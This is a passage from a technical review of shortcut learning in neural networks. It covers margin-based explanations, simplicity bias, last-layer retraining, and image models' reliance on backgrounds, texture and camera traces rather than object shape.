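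The training loss was about a billionth, so the training had not got stuck. The classifier scored about 90% on test examples where the spurious feature agreed with the label, and about 30% on the exceptions, where it didn't. It had used the spurious feature to fit most of the training examples and had fitted each exception by memorising that example's noise. The memorised weights don't help with new exceptions because their noise is different.

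Puli and colleagues explain that training favors the spurious feature because the model can use it to reach the same margin with a smaller weight norm. A margin of 1 from the core feature takes a weight of 1, which adds 1 to the squared norm. The spurious feature is ten times as large, so the same margin takes a weight of only 0.1, which adds 0.01. This weight gives a margin of −1 on each exception, where the spurious feature points to the wrong label, so the example's noise has to contribute +2 to bring the margin up to 1. If the noise of different examples barely overlaps, doing this for $k$ exceptions with $d$ noise dimensions adds about $4k/d$ to the squared norm. With 10 exceptions and 1,000 noise dimensions, the total is about 0.05, far less than the 1 that the core feature adds.

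The maximum-margin classifier provably depends more on the spurious feature than on the core feature if exceptions to the spurious correlation make up less than a tenth of the training data, the spurious feature is large enough, and the inputs have enough dimensions relative to the number of exceptions. It then misclassifies new exceptions at least half the time.

However, the theorem does not cover this experiment, because its constants require several million times as many dimensions as exceptions. Proof constants are often much larger than necessary, but the rough estimate does not support the maximum-margin account either. With about 100 exceptions and 298 noise dimensions, $4k/d$ is about 1.3, which is more than the squared weight norm needed to use the core feature. The maximum-margin account is therefore probably not the whole explanation of this run. The first gradient step favours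 the spurious weight by 8 to 1, since $(2 \times 0.9 - 1) \times 10 = 8$, and some of the reliance may come from early updates that later training had not yet reversed.

An ordinary penalty on large weights did not fix the classifier. In a version with 800 dimensions, the best penalty brought test accuracy to about 50%, and heavier penalties lowered it. Puli and colleagues suggest that a tight limit on the weights favours the spurious feature because it gives the most margin per unit of weight.

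### Making the margins equal

Both skews leave the training examples with unequal margins. Standard training allows this because its loss keeps falling as margins grow, however large they already are. Puli and colleagues reasoned that if unequal margins lead a model to use the spurious feature, a loss that favours equal margins should prevent this.

For their linear task, they prove that if there are more training examples than dimensions and a classifier gives every example exactly the same margin, all its weight is on the core feature. Any weight on the spurious feature would give the majority and the exceptions different margins, and random noise cannot cancel that difference exactly on every example.

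Margin control puts this into practice with losses that fall until the margin reaches a target and rise beyond it. One of its four versions adds a multiple of the squared score to the usual loss. In the linear experiment, margin control reached 100% test accuracy within 5,000 passes.

They then trained networks on Waterbirds, the celebrity photographs labelled by hair colour, and CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled as toxic or not, where mentions of demographic groups are the spurious feature. The table gives worst-group accuracy averaged over two training runs, with the range across the four versions of margin control. For the last two columns, the researchers chose the training settings without knowing which group each example belonged to.

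| Dataset | Standard | Margin control | Standard, groups unknown | Margin control, groups unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 70.8% | 75.9–80.5% | 69.1% | 74.5–78.7% |
| Celebrity hair colour | 72.8% | 79.4–82.8% | 57.5% | 70.3–76.7% |
| CivilComments | 60.1% | 67.8–69.9% | 60.7% | 65.6–67.8% |

Every version beat standard training on every dataset, as the explanation predicts. But this test is about unequal margins in general and can't separate the geometric skew from the statistical one, because a loss that shrinks oversized margins counteracts both.

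The standard run on the celebrity photographs gives some indirect support to the margin explanation. It reached 72.8% with a large step size and a strong penalty on the weights, but scored 20 points lower with a different combination of the two. In the better run, majority and minority examples had similar losses, and therefore similar margins. Puli and colleagues think the large steps made training too unstable to push the margins far apart. But even with margin control, the worst group in Waterbirds has an error rate of about 20%, so unequal margins are unlikely to be the only cause.

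### From linear classifiers to networks

The proofs about both skews and about equal margins apply only to linear classifiers. For their easy tasks, Nagarajan and colleagues also prove the converse, that a linear classifier trained by gradient descent does not rely on the spurious feature if neither skew is present. We shouldn't expect this to carry over to deep networks, which learn their own features and may learn some much more easily than others.

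The cleanest evidence for networks comes from an experiment that isolates the statistical skew. Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of a set of images, adding a spurious feature that matched the label in one copy and contradicted it in the other. They then duplicated the matching copy until it outnumbered the other 10 to 1. Duplicates don't change which classifiers fit the data or how large their weights must be, so the geometry stays the same. Networks trained on the lopsided set nevertheless relied more on the spurious feature than networks trained on the balanced one. This held for a simple network on handwritten digits and for a ResNet on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object.

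The evidence from networks is less direct for the geometric skew. When a coloured line in the CIFAR-10 pictures correlated with the label only during training, a ResNet lost about 10 points or more of accuracy when the correlation was removed. Nagarajan and colleagues attribute the loss to the larger norm a ResNet needs to fit more pictures, but other causes would produce a similar drop.

Puli and colleagues repeated their experiment with a small network with one hidden layer of 200 units, trained on 3,000 examples with 100 dimensions. Standard training again ended below 40% accuracy on the test data, while margin control reached 100%. However, the core feature in that task is still a single clean input, which is much simpler than the shape of a bird.

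### Do too many weights make it worse?

Memorising exceptions takes spare capacity, so spurious correlations might be expected to affect large networks most. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, argue that they do, provided that training gives more weight to the minority examples so that all groups count equally. They use "overparameterisation" to mean making a model larger than it needs to be to fit every training example.

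When training gave extra weight to the minority examples, the narrowest network trained on the celebrity photographs had a worst-group error of 25.6%, while networks large enough to fit all the training data had errors above 60%. On Waterbirds, where only a final classifier was trained on top of a fixed network, the best small model had a worst-group error of 26.6%, and the best model that fitted all the training data had 42.4%. A large model can memorise the minority examples and use the background for the rest. A small model doesn't have the capacity to do this, and since errors on the minority now add more to the loss, it has to learn something that works for all groups. Without the extra weight, models of every size did badly on the worst group.

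Sagawa and colleagues propose that large models tend to learn whichever solution requires the least memorising. Their simulation has 3,000 examples. The spurious correlation fails in 10% of them, and the core feature is so noisy that even the best use of it gets about 16% wrong. A model that relies on the spurious feature must therefore memorise about 300 examples, while one that relies on the core feature must memorise about 480. Large models relied on the spurious feature, and their worst-group error levelled off at around 55%, compared with 28.5% for the best small model. With equal groups, relying on the spurious feature would mean memorising 1,500 examples, and larger models did better on the worst group. The paper's theorem covers only linear classifiers and assumes at least 2,000 majority examples for every exception.

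Under standard training, larger models don't seem to reduce accuracy on the worst-performing group. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2021) varied the depth and width of several image and language networks, and greater size either left worst-group accuracy about the same or improved it. Only networks that had already trained on other data improved with size, not those trained from scratch. This fits with the earlier result, because standard training puts no extra pressure on a small model to get the minority right.

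Puli and colleagues present their linear experiment as a case of the same failure without overparameterisation, since the classifier has 300 weights and 1,000 examples to fit. That is true if overparameterisation means having more weights than examples. It is less clear under Sagawa and colleagues' definition, because the core feature predicts the label perfectly and two weights would be enough to fit all the data. The other 298 are spare capacity, which the classifier used to memorise exceptions. In the run with 1,000 examples but only 200 dimensions, the classifier got every test example right.

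## Which features does a network learn first, and what becomes of the others?

In the linear examples, the classifier received the core feature as a single number. A network that classifies photographs has to construct features such as a bird's shape from pixels, and some features take far more processing than others. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, therefore separate two properties of a feature. Predictivity is how often the feature alone gives the right label in the training data. Availability is how easily a network can extract and use the feature, regardless of its predictivity.

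### Reliable features and easy ones

Hermann and colleagues generated synthetic data so that they could vary the two properties separately. Each example starts as two hidden numbers, a core value $z_c$ and a shortcut value $z_s$. The sign of the core value matches the label 90% of the time, while the researchers set the shortcut's match rate anywhere between 50% and 90%. They then multiply each number by an amplification factor and by its own random direction vector in a 100-dimensional space, and add the two resulting vectors. Raising the shortcut's amplification factor makes it stand out more in the input without making it more reliable.

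Some use of the shortcut is legitimate here, because two noisy guesses are better than one. With a shortcut that is right 85% of the time, and the correlation of 0.6 that the researchers put between the two features' noise, the best rule gives the core value about 2.5 times the shortcut's weight and gets 90.7% right. A fair score has to subtract this legitimate use. Hermann and colleagues have the trained model classify $n = 900$ points spread evenly over the two hidden values. With the model's answers $\hat{y}$ written as +1 or −1, its reliance on the shortcut is

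$$R = \frac{1}{n}\left|\sum_i \hat{y}_i\,\text{sign}(z_{s,i})\right| - \frac{1}{n}\left|\sum_i \hat{y}_i\,\text{sign}(z_{c,i})\right|.$$

$R$ is 1 for a model that follows only the shortcut and −1 for one that follows only the core feature. The shortcut bias is the model's $R$ minus the $R$ of the statistically best classifier. In the 85% case, the best classifier has an $R$ of about −0.67, so a model that used both features equally ($R = 0$) would have a bias of about 0.67.

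Linear models were nearly unbiased, unlike the linear classifier of Puli and colleagues, which relied heavily on a spurious feature of size 10. The difference comes from the data. Here the input has no spare noise dimensions that a model could use to memorise exceptions, and a linear model can offset a feature that is 64 times larger with a weight that is 64 times smaller.

A single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to bias networks toward the amplified feature. When both features predicted the label correctly 90% of the time, networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they relied on it even when it was less reliable than the core feature. Deeper networks had a larger bias on the same data.

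The effect also appeared in images. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square at random positions and used the colour of each to encode one of the hidden values, with the circle as the shortcut. ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, relied more on the circle as the circle grew relative to the square. At an availability ratio of four, the network was biased towards the circle even when the square predicted the label better. In a photograph of a bird, the background likewise usually covers far more pixels than the bird.

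Hermann and colleagues conclude that nonlinear architectures inevitably produce shortcut bias, but their proof covers only very wide two-layer networks and depends on approximations, including the assumption that the data vary little around their averages. Their experiments do show a bias in every family of nonlinear networks they tried, which is good evidence for a general tendency.

### Fast features and lasting influence

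Availability affects how quickly a network learns a feature. In very wide networks trained on squared error, the training error splits into independent parts, and part $i$ shrinks over training time $t$ as $e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $\lambda_i$ is an eigenvalue that depends on the network and the data. If one part's eigenvalue is ten times another's, the second part still has 63% of its initial error when the first is down to 1%.

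*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) shows that in linear networks, shortcut features have large eigenvalues when most training examples cluster around them. It also finds that in small nonlinear networks trained on Waterbirds, the parts with the largest eigenvalues respond mainly to the background.

Lim and colleagues find that features learned more slowly don't fully catch up, because examples vary within each cluster. For example, four clusters could have centres at right angles to each other, at distance 1 from the origin, with two majority clusters holding 45% of the data each and two minority clusters 5% each. By their formula, the fully trained linear model gives a cluster with share $\pi$ and variance $\sigma^2$ a weight of $\pi/(\sigma^2+\pi)$. With a variance of 0.005, the weights are 0.99 for a majority cluster and 0.91 for a minority cluster.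 With a variance of 0.5, they are 0.47 and 0.09.

Hermann and colleagues wouldn't call this a bias. The formula describes the linear model with the lowest squared error, and their score subtracts the best classifier's reliance on the shortcut from the model's own, so a linear model can rely on a shortcut and still be nearly unbiased by their measure.

Puli and colleagues traced shortcut learning to unequal margins, but Lim and colleagues show that the shortcut can still dominate the decision boundary when a method controls the margins. Noise probably explains the disagreement. In the linear experiment that margin control solved completely, the core feature matched the label exactly, but no feature of a photograph matches its label that well.

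### When one feature uses up the error

A stronger claim is that networks use only the simplest feature available, a tendency called simplicity bias. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, using artificial data in which several features each determined the label. One feature was simple because a single threshold separated the labels. The others were harder because the labels alternated in five bands along the axis, so one threshold couldn't separate them.

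After training, Shah and colleagues randomised the simple feature and left all the others intact. The networks' ability to rank examples of one label above examples of the other fell to 0.5, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet when they removed the simple feature before training, networks of the same kind reached 100% accuracy on the same number of examples. The networks could therefore learn the harder features, but hadn't used them because an easier one was there. Adding more of the complex features did not help. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that such demonstrations used partly artificial data because nobody had a rigorous general definition of a feature. They supply one and establish the bias for networks with one hidden layer.

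Gradient starvation may explain why a network learns only some of the predictive features. Hermann and colleagues describe a theoretical account of it by Pezeshki and colleagues (2021). Training changes weights only while examples have a loss, so if one feature removes the loss first, the network has little left from which to learn the others.

A linear classifier with two perfectly predictive features shows how the larger feature limits what is learned from the smaller one. Suppose one feature equals three times the label, the other equals the label, and the loss on each example is $e^{-\text{margin}}$. If both weights start at zero, every training step changes them in the ratio 3 to 1, so they keep that ratio. When the loss has fallen to 1%, the margin is 4.6 and the smaller feature's weight is 0.46. If the classifier had been trained on the smaller feature alone, that weight would be 4.6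 at the same loss. If the larger feature has the opposite sign on a new example, the margin is $-9 \times 0.46 + 0.46 \approx -3.7$, and the classifier is confidently wrong. Longer training would not change the ratio, because no training example contradicts the larger feature.

Hermann and colleagues point out that feature "strength", as Pezeshki and colleagues use the term, mixes predictivity with availability. In this example, only availability differs.

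### A shortcut competing with XOR

The starved feature in a linear classifier still keeps growing in proportion, but starvation can be much worse in a network that has to build the core feature. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) prove this in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* for a case simple enough to follow from start to finish.

Each example is a list of $d$ inputs, each +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two inputs differ and −1 if they match, which is the exclusive-or (XOR) rule. Neither input predicts the label by itself, so a network must learn the combination. The third input, the shortcut, equals the label in a share $1-\lambda$ of the examples and the opposite of the label in the remaining share $\lambda$, the minority. All other inputs are noise.

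The network has one layer of hidden units, and an output weight connects each unit to the network's answer. Training starts from small random weights and goes through three stages.

1. For a very short time, the units sort themselves out. A unit's weight on the shortcut helps only if it has the same sign as the unit's output weight, and training soon brings the two signs into line.
2. The shortcut weights then grow exponentially. The XOR weights grow exponentially too, but with a much smaller start. The shortcut predicts the label on its own, so every unit benefits from it at once, while an input to the XOR rule helps only together with its partner, amid noise from all the other inputs. This makes the initial push on the XOR weights smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$, or 100 for 10,000 inputs. By the end of this stage the network's answer is simply the shortcut's sign.
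3. As the majority's margin grows, its loss shrinks and the shortcut weights grow more slowly. The same shrinking loss now starves the XOR weights, whose updates fall roughly as $e^{-\text{margin}}$.

LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that when a shortcut is present, training the network for as many steps as it would need to learn XOR without one brings its accuracy towards 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority as $d$ grows. Each step uses fresh examples, so the network has no training set to memorise. The failure can therefore occur without memorised exceptions or the maximum-margin solution.

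The third stage of the proof needs a strong assumption, however, which the first two don't. Minority examples have large losses, which push the network away from the shortcut and towards XOR. To keep that push negligible, LaBonte and Muthukumar assume that the minority's share shrinks to zero faster than $1/\log d$ as the number of inputs, $d$, grows. In Waterbirds the minority share is a fixed 5%, so the theorem describes a more extreme case than the dataset researchers usually test on.

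Preliminary evidence is more encouraging when the minority share is fixed. The shortcut stops growing when the margin reaches $\ln((1-\lambda)/\lambda)$, which is $\ln 19 \approx 2.94$ for a 5% minority. The same logarithm set the leftover weight in the linear classifier. In simulations with 100 inputs and ten hidden units, the shortcut weights overshot this level and then fell, and with a large enough minority, several units learned XOR around step 500.

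A simplified version with a single hidden unit gives an idea of the waiting time. With the shortcut at its plateau, the XOR weight grows exponentially at the rate

$$2\lambda(1-\lambda)\ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}.$$

The table applies this formula to an XOR weight that starts at 0.001. Training time is the number of steps times their size.

| Minority share $\lambda$ | Growth rate of the XOR weight | Training time until it overtakes the shortcut |
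|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.40 | 18 |
| 5% | 0.28 | 27 |
| 1% | 0.091 | 84 |
| 0.1% | 0.014 | 571 |

On this account, when minority examples are rare, a network learns the core feature later but can still learn it. The formula leaves out how the growing XOR weight changes the margins, and nobody has yet proved the result for a whole network. The simulated networks also never dropped the shortcut completely. Their hidden units split into two sets, one carrying XOR and the other carrying the shortcut.

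### Is the core feature lost?

A network may still compute a core feature that it doesn't use in its predictions. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained ResNet50 on versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the label in 50%, 95% or all of the training images. They tested each network on ordinary test images and on images of birds against a plain grey background.

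| Background matches label in training | Worst group, ordinary test images | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94% |

The network in the last row was trained without any images of waterbirds on land. It did worse than chance on its worst group, but it classified birds nearly as well as the other networks when the background was removed. It had learned features that distinguish the birds, but the background had more influence on its predictions.

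These networks had already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so they may have learned a good deal about birds before the experiment. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on pictures made of two halves. The top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1, which was the easy shortcut. The bottom half showed the core feature, which was a digit from another pair, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck.

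When the top half always matched the label in training, the networks got 0% of the worst group right, much as Shah and colleagues would predict. The researchers then trained a linear classifier on the signals that reach the network's last layer, using data in which the top half no longer predicted the label. This classifier recovered the core feature with high accuracy for the digits and the clothes, but was much less successful for cars and trucks, where the gap in difficulty was largest. When the shortcut failed in 1% of the networks' training pictures, the classifier recovered the core feature almost as well as possible in all three cases.

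So simplicity bias partly affects which features a network computes and partly which of them it uses. Kirichenko and colleagues say that their results don't contradict those of Shah and colleagues, who had tested only the network's own answers, and only with perfect correlations. The XOR theorem is less encouraging about nearly perfect correlations, but XOR is an unusually hard core feature because neither half of it helps at all on its own, whereas even single pixels help a little to tell a 7 from a 9.

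If the core feature is already there, repairing the network might take very little work. Kirichenko and colleagues call their procedure Deep Feature Reweighting:

1. Train a network in the standard way on all the training data.
2. Throw away the last layer.
3. Build a small dataset with equally many examples from every group. In the main experiments it came from the validation data. They kept the whole of the smallest group and drew an equal number from each of the others.
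4. Train a new last layer on this set and leave the rest of the network alone. A penalty on the size of the weights encourages the new layer to give many features a weight of exactly zero. The researchers did this ten times with different random draws and averaged the weights.

| Dataset | Worst group before | Worst group after | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
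| Celebrity hair colour | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

Accuracy on the worst group rose on every dataset. Average accuracy, weighted by each group's share of the training data, fell, as expected when a network stops relying on a cue that is usually right. The gains on the two image datasets are large enough to leave little doubt that the standard networks contained core features they had been underusing. The results on the two text datasets are less clear, because 25% to 30% of the worst group was still misclassified afterwards.

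### Which layers and neurons carry the shortcut?

In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) disputed the claim that retraining the last layer is enough. They repeated the procedure on Waterbirds with nearly the same result, then applied it to skin lesions from the ISIC archive. Almost half of the benign lesions in their data had a coloured patch on the skin nearby, but none of the malignant ones did, so they had to paste patches into images of malignant lesions to test that combination.

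| Group | Standard training | Last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, pasted patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

The retrained network found many more of the cancers but raised more false alarms. For both labels, it was also 13 to 18 points more accurate with a patch than without one, although a patch should carry no information about the label. One explanation is that the new last layer had learned to tell pasted patches from real ones, which would be a new shortcut introduced by the repair data.

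Le and colleagues looked for the old shortcut inside the network by mapping the image regions that activate each neuron. Some neurons responded only to the patch or other irrelevant areas, and the new layer gave these a weight of zero. Others responded only to the lesion. A third kind responded to the patch when there was one and to the lesion otherwise, and the new layer kept some of these. The evidence is a handful of example images, and the researchers warn that such maps may be inaccurate.

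Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, measured how much each part of a network contributes to the damage from shortcuts. They divided each of four kinds of image network, pretrained on ImageNet, into six blocks of layers. They then trained some blocks on skewed data and the others on clean data, in which the shortcut didn't predict the label. In the most skewed data, the shortcut matched the label in 127 of every 128 images.

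On Waterbirds, a ResNet-18 trained on clean data had an error rate of 2.1%, and one trained on skewed data had an error rate of 18.2%. Training only the last layer on clean data closed 67% of that gap, lowering the error to about 7.4%. Across three datasets and four architectures, the share of the gap closed ranged from 67% to 88%. Tsoy and Konstantinov describe this as the last layer "forgetting" core features. But a last layer only weighs the features that reach it, so the result also fits Kirichenko and colleagues' account, in which most of the damage comes from bad weighting.

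The remaining 12% to 33% is harder to reconcile with "sufficient", because the earlier layers had failed to pass on something useful. Kirichenko and colleagues' figures show no such loss. After retraining, their network classified 92.9% of its worst group correctly, compared with 91.9% for a network trained on balanced backgrounds. The two studies used different networks and correlations of different strengths, so we can't tell from them how much of the core feature standard training destroys.

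Which layers encode the shortcut also depends on what the shortcut is. Tsoy and Konstantinov summarise their results as showing that early layers mostly encode the spurious feature and later layers mostly lose the core one. This fits well for a small digit blended into the corner of a photograph, which one of the four architectures encoded mainly in its second and third blocks. But for gender in the celebrity photographs, the fifth of the six blocks contributed about 60% of the encoding in every architecture. A network can detect the digit from simple local patterns, but it needs many layers to compute gender.

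Findings about single neurons conflict more openly. LaBonte and Muthukumar found separate units for the shortcut and the core feature, which they take as support for last-layer retraining, since it would work by giving the core units more weight. Their network had ten hidden units, and the shortcut was a single input. Le and colleagues found neurons in a ResNet50 that responded to both features. *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* (2025) scores how strongly each neuron depends on spurious features and reports that networks separate these from core features only partially, to a degree that varies with the architecture. Where a neuron responds to both, retraining the last layer can only strengthen or weaken the two together, because a single weight controls them.

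## What do image models rely on besides the object?

In ordinary photographs, unlike in Waterbirds, nobody knows in advance which shortcuts to look for. Researchers can find out what a model relies on by testing it on photographs from new places or by editing the photographs. Editing isolates a single cue but produces images that no camera would take.

### Backgrounds

Biologists monitor wildlife with camera traps, cameras triggered by heat or motion. A camera trap stays in one spot, so all the animals it photographs appear against the same background. If coyotes are common at one waterhole, a classifier can learn to label pictures of that waterhole "coyote" and then mislabel other animals at a similar waterhole where coyotes are rare.

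In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) studied this problem using images from twenty camera traps. They trained systems on images from a handful of locations and tested them on images from new ones. The systems did poorly there, especially when they had to name the animal and not just find it.

These failures occur on natural photographs, but the background is only one possible cause. Lighting also changes between locations, and different regions have different animals. Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, attribute sharp accuracy losses in some new regions to both new backgrounds and species the model had never seen. A classifier that misnames an unfamiliar species may not be using a shortcut. *WildIng* (2026) still uses the images from the 2018 study, alongside photographs from the African savanna, and lists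 other difficulties in them, such as motion blur, poor light at night and animals very close to the lens.

Editing the images separates the effect of the background from these other causes. Xiao and colleagues did this in *Noise or Signal* (2020) using ImageNet-9, a set of ImageNet photographs sorted into nine broad classes. They first removed the objects, and models could still classify many of the pictures from the background alone. Backgrounds therefore contain usable information, but a model might use it only when the object is missing.

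Their second test kept the object in view. In one set of images, Mixed-Same, they pasted each object onto a background from its own class. In the other, Mixed-Rand, the background came from a random class and so gave no information about the label. The researchers call the difference in accuracy between the two sets the background gap. They cut and pasted the objects in both sets, so traces of the editing can't explain the gap.

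Suppose a classifier follows the background in 10% of images and correctly names the object in the rest. It gets every Mixed-Same image right. On Mixed-Rand, with nine equally common classes, the background still matches the object's class one time in nine, so the classifier's accuracy is $10\% \times 8/9 \approx 8.9$ points lower than on Mixed-Same. This gap slightly understates how often the classifier follows the background.

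The gap also combines any help from a matching background with any harm from a mismatched one. A neutral background can help separate these effects. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) pastes objects onto plain black, plain white or random noise with the same balance of coarse and fine detail as many natural scenes. But a cow on a black background is an unusual picture, so a drop in accuracy may partly reflect unfamiliarity.

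The studies from 2018 and 2020 established that networks use backgrounds, but they tested older models, so they don't show how large the effect is in current ones.

### Texture against shape

A network that ignores the background can still rely on different aspects of an object's appearance than people do. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) tested this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* with cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. They made these images by style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another.

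The best-known example in "ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture" is an image of a cat with elephant skin. A standard ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%, "indri" (a lemur) 26.4% and "black swan" 9.6%, leaving about 0.1% for all other answers, including every kind of cat. Across the experiment, the networks strongly favoured texture, while people favoured shape.

Geirhos and colleagues then trained the same kind of network on Stylized-ImageNet, in which style transfer had replaced the original textures. Texture no longer helped predict the label, so the network came to rely on shape. The preference for texture therefore depends at least partly on the training data.

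Part of the texture bias arises because texture covers more pixels than shape in the test images. Texture fills an object's surface, while shape is only its outline, so doubling the object's height and width doubles the outline but quadruples the surface. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) points out that style transfer also spreads the texture over the background. When the researchers turned the background white and then gradually restored it, a ResNet-50's preference for texture rose in proportion. The preference also rose when they enlarged the object. Hermann and colleagues found the same effect of pixel footprint with circles and squares.

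A second objection is that the score can rise even if a model gets no better at recognizing shape. Researchers usually take the answers that match either the shape or the texture and report the share that match the shape. Doshi and colleagues note in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) that this share also rises if the model gets worse at recognizing texture.

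The table gives figures from *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, published in May 2026, for images in which only the outer contour conveyed the shape, with no shading. The last column is the first column divided by the sum of the first two.

| | Correct by shape | Correct by texture | Shape as a share of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five leading networks, average | 35% | 27% | 56% |
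| People | 87% | 56% | 61% |

People recognised the shape about two and a half times as often as the networks did, as the first column shows. The figures in the last column are similar for people and networks, but they come from different tests. The researchers measured the probability that each network gave to both cues in a conflicting image, whereas they told people which cue to name. The people's 61% therefore doesn't measure preference, and its closeness to 56% means little. The difference in shape accuracy is too large for the change of instructions to explain, since people named shapes correctly more often than the networks named either cue.

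The networks in this table also answered by shape somewhat more often than by texture, so calling them "strongly biased towards texture" would be wrong, and "bad at shape" fits them better.

### Can networks see a whole shape?

Shape can mean the curve of an ear or the arrangement of ears, legs and tail that makes up an animal. *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (2018) concluded that networks encode short edges and how neighbouring edges relate, but are insensitive to how the edges fit together as a whole. In *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape*, Baker and Elder (2022) avoided texture by using animal silhouettes. They compared intact silhouettes with versions that kept the local features but disrupted their arrangement, and concluded that networks lack people's sensitivity to that arrangement.

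The anagrams of Doshi and colleagues suggest that this is no longer true of all networks. Each anagram is a pair of pictures built from the same 16 square patches. In one order the patches look like a wolf, for example, and in another like an elephant. A model that only tallied the local patterns would have to give the same answer for both pictures, so Doshi and colleagues gave credit only when a model recognised both.

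Across 86 models, the scores varied widely. According to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, the best performers were transformers, networks in which every patch of an image can exchange information with every other patch. They learned either without labels, like DINOv2, or by matching images with text, like SigLIP2 and EVA-CLIP. When the researchers limited the distance over which patches could exchange information, the high scorers failed. This is good evidence that these models combine distant parts of an image.

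Other tests are less favourable to the networks. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) compared 50 people with 1,038 models on recognising objects with fragmented outlines. People stayed highly accurate even when the outlines were badly broken, while most models scored near the 8.3% expected from guessing among twelve answers. But the models ranged from small networks trained on a few hundred samples to models trained on more than five billion images, so the typical result is a poor guide to how well the best ones perform.

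In September 2026, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University published a study in *iScience* that compared more than 200 neural networks with people. They altered 240 images from 48 everyday categories, the news agency dpa reports in *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen*. Some images became black silhouettes, and others showed only a texture, such as fur without an outline. A third kind was filled with many small copies of an object, which kept the internal details but destroyed the overall outline.

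No network matched the human pattern across all conditions. The networks did worse than people whenever recognition depended only on the silhouette. Models trained on both images and text were generally more like people, but not when the researchers disrupted the overall shape or tested it alone.

In a follow-up experiment, the team filled the outlines of animals and objects with small crosses. People still named the object easily, but most of the networks failed and gave answers such as "crossword puzzle", "window grid" and "chain mail" for cats and butterflies.

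The label "chain mail" may not be a mistake here, since the picture contains both a mesh of crosses and the outline of a cat, and a network that must choose one label has no instruction to favor the outline. The experiment shows that networks and people weight the two cues differently, but it doesn't show that the same networks misidentify cats in photographs, where outline and fur agree.

*BareBones* (2026) extends the silhouette test to vision-language models, which take both images and text as input. All the models tested did well on colour photographs but badly on bare silhouettes of the same objects. The paper attributes this to over-reliance on texture. However, the silhouettes also lack colour, shading and internal edges, so losing any of these could explain the drop.

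The silhouette results and the anagram results can both be right. An anagram keeps the features inside the outline and changes only their arrangement, so a model can do well by recognising an eye above a trunk. A silhouette removes those features. Some networks may therefore be able to combine distant parts but still be poor at recognising an object from its outline alone.

Researchers also disagree about the cause. Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, argues that texture bias in purely feed-forward convolutional networks comes from their architecture, and that more data or altered training images won't remove it. The high anagram scores of transformers are consistent with this, although those models also differ from older networks in how they were trained. The Stylized-ImageNet result is harder to reconcile with Kayyam's claim, because changing only the training data shifted the same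 architecture from texture towards shape. Kayyam could reply that the network had only become worse at using texture, which a relative score can't rule out.

Outside a laboratory, elephant skin almost always belongs to an elephant, so texture isn't spurious merely because people pay less attention to it. Texture becomes a shortcut when a model has to work where texture is hidden or misleading. The New York team lists fog, dusk and partly hidden objects as such conditions, with self-driving cars as one application. The concern is plausible, but a cat made of crosses is very different from a pedestrian in fog, and only tests on real scenes can show how well the result carries over.

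### Traces of the camera

Networks also pick up patterns that people can't see. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues studied visual encoders, which turn an image into a list of numbers for other systems to use, in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (2025). One example is CLIP, which learned by matching images to captions. Two images count as similar if their lists are close together. Ramos and colleagues found that this similarity depends partly on what the photographs show and partly on how they were taken and processed, including the camera model and the JPEG compression. A search for similar pictures can therefore return different results depending on how the stored files were compressed.

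A follow-up, *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026), treats these traces as a learned shortcut. Photographers' settings vary with the subject, so the camera's traces carry some information about it. According to Sina's news account of the work, *你的相机型号，正在悄悄告诉AI你拍的是什么* (2026), the researchers examined 40 million web images that still had their camera records and used the captions to sort them into 6,238 topics. Football pictures tended to have long focal lengths, and exposure times differed between pictures of birds and pictures of kitchens.

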